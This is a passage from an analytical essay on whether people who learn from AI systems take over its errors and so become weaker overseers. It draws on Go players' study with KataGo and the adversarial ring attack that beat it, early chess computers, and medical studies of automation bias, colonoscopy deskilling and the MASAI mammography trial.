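The best players nevertheless changed their openings the most. *The dual edges of AI* reports that the ten most common corner patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of the corner patterns played that year by the top tenth of professionals, and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. In 2003, they made up 4% or less in both groups. These results are compatible because weaker players had more large errors to remove, while stronger players more closely followed the patterns the programs played most often.

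One proposed explanation is that top players adopted more because they could better understand patterns that the programs do not explain. They may also have studied longer, or had more to lose by falling behind. Whatever the reason, this makes it harder to choose overseers. A hospital that picks its most accurate radiologists to check the software may be picking those who have adopted the most from it.

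### What players say about studying with AI

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because his moves are so much like a program's. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, reproduces an *MIT Technology Review* article by Michelle Kim on how Shin and other professionals study. Each morning Shin opens KataGo, follows the blue spot that marks its recommended move, and rearranges the stones to work out the reason for it. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk (Go) League, cited in the article, his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players.

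These figures are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. In Shin and colleagues' data, about 40% of moves matched KataGo's, even though most of the games were played before AlphaGo. The two rates come from different parts of the game and aren't directly comparable, but players who had never seen such a program must have often agreed with KataGo because both found good moves. Shin Jin-seo should match it more often than most players because he is stronger. The rate at which he matches its mistakes would be better evidence of copying.

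Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, said in an interview that she had to abandon what she had learned before because the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong. The program showed her win rates but no explanations. She said that learning from it is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, said that the top players can imitate AI's moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them.

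This fits poorly with the idea that top players adopt the new patterns because they understand them, though it fits quite well with the evidence against memorisation. People can learn to recognise good positions from thousands of examples and then judge new ones well, without being able to say what they are looking for. The radiologist learned this way too, from her library of marked mammograms. A player who relies on a feeling has much less to examine than one who knows a principle and can ask when it fails, as the pupil with the proof did for divisibility by 27.

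If some of Kim Chae-young's old intuitions were right where the program is wrong, she gave those up along with the bad ones, and match rates would not show the loss. An organisation that wanted to keep such knowledge would have to use a standard other than the program to find out which of its experts' old habits still worked.

Studying with AI has made some players more critical of other people's play. Kim Chae-young used to think the top male players were invincible. After checking their games with a program, she knows that they make mistakes, and she says this broke a psychological barrier. However, she relied on the program to determine what counted as a mistake. Women had long had less access to the strongest training partners, so the programs gave them opportunities that human teachers had not.

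Players may come to see faults in an older machine. Shin Jin-seo said that the AlphaGo of 2016 still had flaws and that he thought he could beat it by targeting them. He has since trained on stronger programs, so some of his knowledge did not come from AlphaGo. An overseer who learned from one system and now checks an older or weaker one is in a similar position, and a better one than someone who checks the same system she learned from.

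### Chess computers and human blunders

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka studied the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which were more training partners than sources of new ideas. Shops in Western Europe sold them from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had to wait until about 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977, and Soviet players should have caught up after 1989.

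Players' ratings in the two regions followed this pattern. Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating, which is based on results, by about 11 points. This made a player rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent without access. Only players weaker than the best computers of their time benefited, and the benefit was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human partners were harder to find.

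Gaessler and Piezunka then examined games between Western and Soviet players in which the opponent blundered. They defined a blunder as a move that the modern program Stockfish rated in the worst tenth of all moves. An opponent's blunders made any player more likely to win, but they helped players with access to chess computers less than others. Computers don't blunder from tiredness or lost concentration as people do, so players who trained against them had less practice at noticing and exploiting sudden mistakes.

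The study measures access by region and does not record who owned a computer, so it can't show that the players who trained most with computers were the ones who missed these chances. Players in the two regions also differed in other ways, such as how their coaches taught them. But the explanation is plausible, and another result supports it. Western players seem to have improved more with white than with black, although the difference was not statistically clear. Early chess computers always played the same first move as white, which made them dull opponents for someone practising with black.

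For an overseer, the missing practice could matter as much as any wrong belief. Suppose the radiologist's training library contained only images that the software had read correctly. She would learn nothing false and her scores on ordinary images would rise, but she would get no practice at spotting the software's mistakes. Premise 4, that new skill does not make up for what is lost, can therefore hold even for a pupil who has learned no errors from the AI.

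Players who compete against a program see its bad moves as well as its good ones and can win by exploiting the bad ones, so they may learn its weaknesses even if they get worse at punishing human players' weaknesses. Players who study the program's recommendations as model answers don't have that incentive to look for bad moves. Professional Go players do both, but accounts of their daily work mostly describe studying recommendations.

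Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that training programs might teach better if they sometimes made deliberate mistakes. This would keep players alert to the mistakes of a tired opponent. Deliberate mistakes would help an overseer less, because she most needs to recognise errors that the system makes without any sign that something is wrong, and its designers can't plant examples of errors they don't know about.

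## Whether pupils notice their teacher's mistakes, with two cases from Go

Professionals had studied with KataGo for about three years when researchers showed in 2022 that it had a serious flaw. They found the flaw by training another program to beat KataGo, and people then learned to exploit it without a computer's help. We can ask whether KataGo's pupils had picked up this error, and why they hadn't exposed it themselves.

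### Rings of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two touching stones there have six. The player who controls more of the board wins, so losing a large group often decides the game.

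In a cyclic group, the stones form a ring, usually with some enemy stones inside it. The ring needs liberties like any other group, and a beginner can count them. But KataGo often rated a ring as safe when the opponent was about to capture it.

Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested an explanation. The neural network passes information from each point to its neighbours, so information about liberties can travel around the ring and back to where it started. If nothing marks those liberties as already counted, the network may count them again, and a ring with four liberties might look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

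*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives some evidence that the ring shape causes KataGo's mistake. The researchers built two positions that differed only in the colour of a few stones, which completed a ring in one position and broke it in the other. The score, every group's liberties and the best next moves were the same in both, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

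### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo learned by playing itself, while the attacking program learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could also use to predict KataGo's replies. The attacking program started with random moves against early versions of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it began to win.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick with a handwritten rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It learned to use rings and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human.

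The attacker leaves some stones that look lost, lets KataGo build a ring around them, and slowly surrounds the ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often this estimate collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it received a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

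### What people could see

Kellin Pelrine, an expert on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the attack against several more top programs.

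People also seem to notice the danger when the attack is used against them. The team's expert analysis of one game found that KataGo could have saved its ring with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. But the analyst knew how the game ended, and a trap looks more obvious in hindsight. The games on the public server are better evidence because those players had to respond as the trap developed, though some of them may have won because the attacker plays badly in general or because they never built a ring.

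People who had learned from KataGo had not picked up its tendency to misjudge rings. This counts against a strong version of premise 3, on which pupils take on all of their teacher's errors. But this was an easy mistake to notice, because counting liberties is among the first things a Go player learns, usually from a person or a book, and anyone can check the count on the board.

KataGo's pupils also had few chances to learn this error. Rings are rare in normal play, so someone who studies KataGo's recommended moves will seldom see it misjudge one. The radiologist's training library, by contrast, included the software's misses. The ring flaw is therefore weak evidence about errors that a system makes in common cases, such as wrongly recommending a common corner pattern.

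### Why years of study had not exposed the flaw

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* says that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaw before. A professional may still have seen KataGo misjudge a ring and not considered it important.

Studying to play well is a poor way to find such a flaw. The attacker opens with bad moves and lets KataGo take a huge lead, which no one trying to improve would do. Training the attacker also took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and a person can't play nearly as many games as that involves. Consulting a second program might not have helped either. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, had the same weakness, so they could also have rated a doomed ring as safe.

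None of this shows that learning from KataGo made professionals less likely to find the flaw. Players who had never studied with a program didn't find it either, though they had fewer opportunities. To show that the teaching was responsible, we would need to compare these professionals with equally strong players who had the same access to KataGo but learned elsewhere.

People can find some errors by hand if they look for them. The project grew out of a position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, devised to confuse KataGo. The team describes a hand-built position in which Black can always win by connecting some separated groups, which is trivial for a person. When KataGo plays both sides from there, Black loses 40% of the time. The position revealed an error without any attacking program, though it gave nobody a way to beat KataGo because it would hardly arise in a real game.

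### Repairing KataGo

Once Wu knew about the ring attack, he could use human knowledge to correct KataGo. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started with a ring attack under way. Wu chose the starting positions by hand and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that had trained on the attack and searched ahead before moving. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version with a variation of the attack. It still captured rings, but in one of these games the ring was in the middle of one side instead of the corner.

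More search did not solve the problem. The researchers took five positions from games an earlier version had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won, and let it search a billion steps in each. It chose a losing move in all five. More training on rings may work better, since the attacker needed much more computing power to beat the repaired version than the old one. We can't tell from these results how the 2026 versions would do against a newly trained attacker.

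Go players are still looking for KataGo's errors. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews Nate Morse, a Go teacher who belongs to an online community that collects positions KataGo misjudges and uses them to train it. Members especially want to find groups of stones whose safety it gets wrong. Morse says KataGo now usually makes this mistake in very complicated positions, which suggests that the remaining errors may be harder for people to recognise than a doomed ring.

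### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, whose moves often match a program's, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He started each game with two stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points. He lost the first. He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves, according to a Korean newspaper report by 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Two days later he won the third by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

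PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten earlier versions without a head start. Shin is a far better player, but he had to win by playing good Go, whereas Pelrine knew about one large error in KataGo's play and steered every game towards it. The two results are not directly comparable, because KataGo had trained against ring attacks by the time Shin played it. Still, knowing where a system goes wrong can evidently help more against it than a great deal of general skill, as premise 2 would lead us to expect.

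In 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), Shin attributes his comeback to playing his own Go and relying less on what AI had taught him. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying he had "simply copied AI moves", which led to heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses. He lost only one game in the match, so the frequent losses were probably in practice games. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that his strategy of avoiding fights and building territory worked.

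If this account is right, Shin had picked up a habit from KataGo that hurt him in games against it, and he dropped the habit once he saw the results. The habit may not have been a mistake when KataGo did it. Starting a complicated fight may be a good choice for a program that can judge how the fight will turn out, but a bad one for a pupil who can't judge that or follow up the move well.

Morse's account of the match is more complicated. He recalls Shin saying in an interview that an odd early move by KataGo unsettled him in the first game. Shin thought KataGo was trying to exploit him, played too defensively, and then attacked too hard to make up for it. In the second game, Shin did fight KataGo in the middle of the game, and still won. He also played a long, difficult corner sequence without a mistake because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. The sequence filled much of the corner,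 leaving KataGo less room to overcome his head start. So Shin won partly by using what KataGo had taught him, not only by setting it aside.

The comeback may have had other causes. Morse says the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo more aggressive when its opponent has a head start. He also says FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who start with two stones. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But Shin is much stronger than the average professional, and Live in the Future reports that he had five hours for each game, whereas players have about a minute per move against FineArt. Three games are too few to tell how much his change of approach mattered.

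### Winning a game and finding a mistake

Even a longer series of wins would not show that Shin could reliably recognise KataGo's mistakes. Live in the Future subtracts his winning margins from his head start of about 18 points. By this rough measure, KataGo outplayed him by 13.5 points in the second game and by about 7 in the third. Shin could have won both games without noticing any of KataGo's bad moves, as long as his own mistakes didn't use up his whole head start.

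An overseer's job is different because the radiologist must decide whether a particular result is wrong, and being good enough overall doesn't count. She also gets no head start. Shin found out within a few hours that an approach had failed, and had a clear defeat to learn from before the second game. A radiologist who approves a result that missed a tumour may not hear about it for years, if ever.

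Shin did learn something about how KataGo behaves. Live in the Future quotes him as saying that KataGo is "too perfect", because it won't take unlikely gambles even when it is losing. A person who knows this can plan around it. However, KataGo's caution may have come partly from the settings the organisers chose, and it isn't a mistake about who is winning.

### Recognising errors and looking for them

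To catch an error, an overseer first has to examine the case closely enough, and then has to recognise that something is wrong. If *a* is the share of the system's errors that she examines closely, and *r* is the share of those that she recognises, then

catch rate = *a* · *r*

Premise 3 is mainly about *r*, because an overseer who shares an error can examine it closely and still approve it. With KataGo's rings, *r* was probably high for any competent player, but *a* was close to zero because hardly anyone was looking at rings.

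How many cases an overseer examines can matter more than a partial loss of her ability to recognise errors. Suppose she examines a tenth of the system's errors and recognises 90% of those, so she catches 9% of all the errors. After learning from the system she recognises only 60% of the errors she examines, but her employer now has her examine half of them all, so she catches 30%. If learning from the system instead makes her trust it more, she may examine fewer cases and catch fewer errors, even if she hasn't taken over any of its mistakes.

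Whether she notices a mistake also depends on what she is looking for. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes Shin's book, where he writes that true study with AI means imagining moves that go beyond its recommendations. This critical way of learning could reveal a good move that KataGo has overlooked. But he is looking for better moves in positions that strong players reach. This kind of study would be unlikely to lead him to a ring, because he would have to play badly on purpose to get there.

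An experiment could separate the two abilities by asking professionals to review games with KataGo's evaluations on the screen, some of them wrong by an outside standard. Half of the players would be warned that there were errors to find. If the warned players caught many more errors, the unwarned players had mostly failed to look. If even the warned players missed the errors, and those who had studied longer with KataGo missed more, that would support premise 3. With rings, a warning would probably be enough. With a bad corner pattern that KataGo has recommended to them for years, players might examine the mistake and still think it was the right move.

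## What radiologists and other clinicians take over from AI

Researchers have better ways to find out who was right in medicine than in Go, where it is hard to grade a professional's moves without a program much like the one she learned from. If a radiologist suspects breast cancer, a laboratory can examine a tissue sample, and the result doesn't depend on how she or the software read the mammogram. If she and the software both miss a cancer, it may grow until the patient notices a lump. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an interval cancer, and researchers can check the earlier mammogram to see whether it was already visible.

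These standards have gaps. Doctors mostly take tissue from spots that somebody flagged, so biopsies expose false alarms sooner than misses. Interval cancers can take two years to appear, and some were too small to see at the screening. A small bowel polyp that everyone overlooked may never be found. Medicine is still the best place to test premise 3, that people who learn from a system take over some of its errors, because it can reveal mistakes that a system shares with the people it taught.

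### Wrong advice on the screen

Most of the medical experiments study doctors while AI is assisting them. They reveal little about what doctors learn, but they do measure how often doctors catch an error while the system is running, and many overseers work this way.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3%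 and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Even the most experienced group therefore misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions but include none made without a suggestion, so we can't say how many of the mistakes came from the advice and how many from the images.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with software marks and once without them as a baseline. On some scans the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed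 at 19 for very experienced readers.

With so few readings, the experts may have shown no change by chance. The type of error may also explain this. A false mark directs the reader to one spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss. When software misses a tumour, there is no mark to examine, so skill at dismissing false alarms is of little use.

Other experiments have had similar results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Pathologists with an AI assistant did better overall but followed its wrong suggestions on hard cases. This resembles the trained overseer in the earlier arithmetic, who made fewer mistakes but also caught fewer of the system's mistakes. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on ultrasound operators during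 live scanning.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that a reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. It also mentions algorithmic aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a trainee radiologist's answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion, which helps to separate copying from confusion. The same scoring would help to test whether trainees have absorbed the AI's errors, since a trainee who is shown no suggestion might still give the incorrect answer that the AI would have given.

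### Errors that remain when the advice stops

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people repeat an AI system's errors after they stop using it. They invented a disease and showed participants pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice test before starting.

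Some participants then saw a label from a supposed AI system above each picture. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 pictures. They were wrong for all ten pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells, although people could classify these quite easily without help.

In the second experiment, 199 people classified the 60 pictures either with or without the labels, and then everyone classified 25 more without them. On the 40/60 pictures in this second set, people who had previously had the labels were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 5% for people who had never had them. Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other pictures that had a right answer.

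In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 pictures with the labels and 40 without. Some had the labels first, and the others had them second. Those who started with the labels got 37% of the 40/60 pictures wrong with them and 33% wrong after they were removed. Those who started without the labels got only 7% wrong before seeing any labels.

The third experiment had no group that worked without the labels throughout. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) added such a group in a version with 243 people. This time the AI was always wrong on the pictures with 60% dark cells, and some participants first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives people's error rates on those pictures.

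| Experiment | With the AI's labels | After the labels stopped | People who had not had the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, with warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence for premise 3. The pictures had only two possible answers, so anyone who misjudged a picture the AI had mislabelled gave the same answer as the AI. Suppose the participants had then overseen the AI, judging each picture alone and disputing any label that differed from their own answer. In the second experiment, people who had never been given the labels would have caught 95% of the AI's errors, and people who had previously used them would have caught 82%.

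Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have stopped looking carefully while they had the labels and been slow to start again, or they may have learned a new way of classifying the pictures. The researchers point out that slow readjustment should wear off, but the errors in the third experiment stayed high. They also included pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had seen the AI's labels tended to classify these in the direction of its error. In the second experiment they did so for 2.9 of the five pictures on average, compared with 2.2 for people who had not seen the labels.

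I find the second explanation more convincing because the AI's labels fit a simple rule. In the 2023 experiments, every label given to participants looking for dark cells was consistent with calling a sample positive when at least 40% of its cells were dark. Someone who picked up the rule, perhaps without noticing, would get the 40/60 pictures wrong and would also call the evenly split ones positive.

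The 2026 results also hint at this. The AI was then wrong on pictures with 60% dark cells, as if it required a larger majority than the instructions did. A person who adopted that stricter rule should find pictures with 40% dark cells easier, since they are further from the new dividing line. After the labels stopped, unwarned participants got 6% of those pictures wrong, compared with 13% for people who had never had the labels. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is what we would expect if people had moved the dividing line and not merely become careless.

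People do not seem to need much trust in a system to adopt its errors, and knowing that it is sometimes wrong is evidently not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment of 2023, 58% of the people who had the labels said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in them, as did about 81% of participants in the third experiment.

The warning may have helped, but the evidence is mixed. In another of the 2026 experiments, it cut the later error rate on these pictures from about 28% to 14%. In the experiment in the table, however, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly after the labels stopped. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning worked, because the warned group did not do significantly worse than people who had never had the labels. But the warned group's error rate was more than twice as high. The warning also came before people had seen any labels, so it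 may have made them learn less from the AI. It might not help a radiologist who has already used her software for years.

The experiments also differ from medical training in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller than it would be among doctors. The participants were students and people recruited online, with no other knowledge of the disease that might have contradicted the AI. The AI's mistakes were all of one kind and made up a sixth of the pictures in most of the experiments, so the pattern was easy to pick up. A radiologist would see the software miss a particular type of tumour much less often, but she would also see many more images.

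The effect may not last. Vicente and Matute (2023) write that biased recommendations can influence people in the long term, but they tested people in the same session, on the next 25 or 40 pictures, and the later experiments took only about 14 minutes. The error may be gone by the next day, although a system that someone uses every day would keep reinforcing it.

The experiments also do not test premise 4, that the skill people gain does not make up for the errors they take over from the AI. The participants had little skill to gain, because they already knew the rule and made hardly any mistakes without help.

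There is some evidence that clinicians pick up a model's way of judging. Vicente and Matute (2026) cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues on a model that predicts which children with a swollen kidney have a blockage. A group of clinicians who repeatedly saw its predictions changed how they made decisions without intending to. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model relied on. If so, the clinicians would share the model's errors wherever those criteria fail, but might judge better elsewhere.

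### How people absorb a bias case by case

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI system's answer may not protect a doctor from bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people recorded their judgements first and still became more biased.

In one experiment, participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained a neural network on earlier participants' answers, which leaned slightly towards sad. The network exaggerated this bias and classified about 65% of the sets as more sad. New participants first did the task alone and classified 49.9% of the sets as more sad. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and decided whether to change theirs.

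Their first answers in this phase were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned a bias from its answers to earlier sets rather than deferring to its current one. Another group saw answers from other people instead and showed no such drift. The people's answers were less biased than the network's, which explains part of the difference. How the answers were labeled also mattered, since participants picked up less of the network's bias when the researchers told them that its answers came from a person.

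Hiding the software's marks until a radiologist has recorded her reading keeps the marks from influencing that reading, but she can still learn from them afterwards. If she sees the marks after every case, she learns a little from them each time, including when the software is wrong.

In a further experiment, participants watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right, again answering before the algorithm did. They worked with three algorithms: one that was always correct, one that was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one that made random errors of the same average size. With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high at the start to 2.7 points too high. With the random one, their bias did not change significantly. With the correct one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

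People therefore seem to absorb a system's consistent errors but not its random ones, which makes sense if they are learning a pattern. Only the consistent errors, such as regularly missing one kind of tumour, matter for premise 3. If software misses a tumour at random, a radiologist can learn little from the miss, so she should remain a good check on similar errors.

The participants took over only a small part of the bias. Even when they worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks, they shifted by about 5 points, compared with the algorithm's bias of 25. But the shift grew with each block, and Glickman and Sharot didn't follow them long enough to see where it would stop.

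The accurate algorithm improved people's judgement about as much as the biased one distorted it, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A hospital therefore can't learn much about shared errors by asking its radiologists how much the software has changed their readings.

The algorithm stayed in use throughout both of these experiments, so neither shows what people retain once it is gone. Glickman and Sharot did test people afterwards in an experiment with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Of the pictures it generated of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing a series of these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. The question has no definite right answer, so the result is better evidence that the pictures influenced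 people than that people adopted an error. The test also followed immediately after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to find out how long such effects last.

### Skill gained and lost in colonoscopy

Most studies of doctors cover longer periods than these experiments, but they measure overall skill, not which errors doctors share with the software. Several concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes polyps. Software can mark possible polyps on the live video.

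*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

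The doctors did not choose which patients to examine without the software, so their choices can't explain the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would make adenomas less common among them, but they also included more men, who have more adenomas than women. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But all four centres got the software at about the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without it, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed.

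According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk said he was surprised by the results and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The doctors had decades of experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to software alerting them. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of knowledge, and might be easier to reverse.

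Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in their Norwegian trial. Its six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and in 27.2% after it was removed. The inexperienced doctors neither clearly gained nor clearly lost skill, but the evidence on them is thin because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

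*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors who worked both with and without AI software. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without the software, while the others showed no significant change. The study had no comparison group that never used the software, so the better doctors may have improved simply because they had three more years of practice.

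| Study | Doctors | Detection without the software, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 very experienced | Any adenoma: 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | Polyp of at least 5 mm: 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | Polyp of at least 5 mm: 31.9% → 36.3%, no change after adjustment |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 of mixed ability | Any adenoma: rose among the better doctors, no significant change among the others |

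*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish and Norwegian studies may disagree partly because they counted different growths. The review notes that many of the additional adenomas doctors find with the software are tiny. If doctors come to rely on it mainly to find tiny growths, they would miss more of those when it is off. The Polish study would record this loss, but the Norwegian one would not, since it ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm. Consistent with this explanation, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change in the Polish study.

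How well a doctor can oversee polyp-detection software depends largely on which polyps she no longer finds herself. Suppose she stops looking for the tiny growths that the software reliably marks but remains as good as ever at finding the flat ones it tends to miss. She would still catch as many of its misses as before. If she instead searched less carefully everywhere, she would catch fewer. Her detection rate without the software would fall in both cases, so that rate alone can't show whether she has become worse at catching the software's misses.

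Assessing premises 3 and 4 requires a different measure: doctors' accuracy without the software on the cases it gets wrong, before and after they learn from it. None of these colonoscopy studies reports this. Nor does the earlier trial of twelve residents reading breast ultrasound images, in which those who learned from software scored almost as high as those who learned from an expert. If the software was wrong about ten of those images, the residents who learned from it could have repeated all ten mistakes and still nearly matched the other group by doing better on the remaining images.

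In colonoscopy, polyps that both the doctor and the software miss are hard to count because they leave no record. Researchers could instead choose recorded examinations in which the software missed a polyp that a doctor found and a laboratory confirmed, then show them to doctors who had and hadn't worked with the software. For mammograms, they could use earlier images in which an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) was already visible.

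### Double reading and the MASAI trial

Breast screening has long used double reading as a safeguard, with two radiologists judging each mammogram independently so that one may see what the other has missed. The second reader adds less when the two tend to make the same mistakes, and the same is true of a person overseeing an AI system.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, randomly assigned participants to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. As Lund University explains, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. In an earlier analysis, described in ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

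The most recent results, from January 2026, cover interval cancers. They appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, which also reports sensitivity (the share of cancers that the screening found) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared).

| | Ordinary double reading | Screening with AI |
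|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that screening with AI would not lead to many more interval cancers, and it succeeded. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones.

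The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The published rates imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore don't seem to be ones that would have been noticed before the next screening. Some would probably have appeared later, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure than sensitivity of what each arrangement missed.

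MASAI also avoids a weakness of many experiments, which show radiologists a far higher proportion of cancers than they see at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred had it in MASAI. Radiologists may check the software's assessment much more carefully when they expect cancer in half of the images than when they expect it in at most one in a hundred.

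The AI arrangement is clearly less independent than double reading. If the software gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible tumour, the woman will probably have one reader instead of two, and that reader will probably see no mark on the tumour. The software's mistake therefore weakens the human check in the case where it is needed. In ordinary double reading, a miss by the first radiologist does not affect whether the second one looks or what she sees.

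Even so, women in the AI group did at least about as well. One likely reason is that the software finds cancers that two radiologists would both have missed, since radiologists also share errors with each other. Two radiologists with similar training, even working separately, may be a weaker check than one radiologist and a program with different weaknesses. Replacing the second reader with software can therefore reduce independence in one respect without causing more missed cancers, as long as the software catches more additional cancers than the second reader would have.

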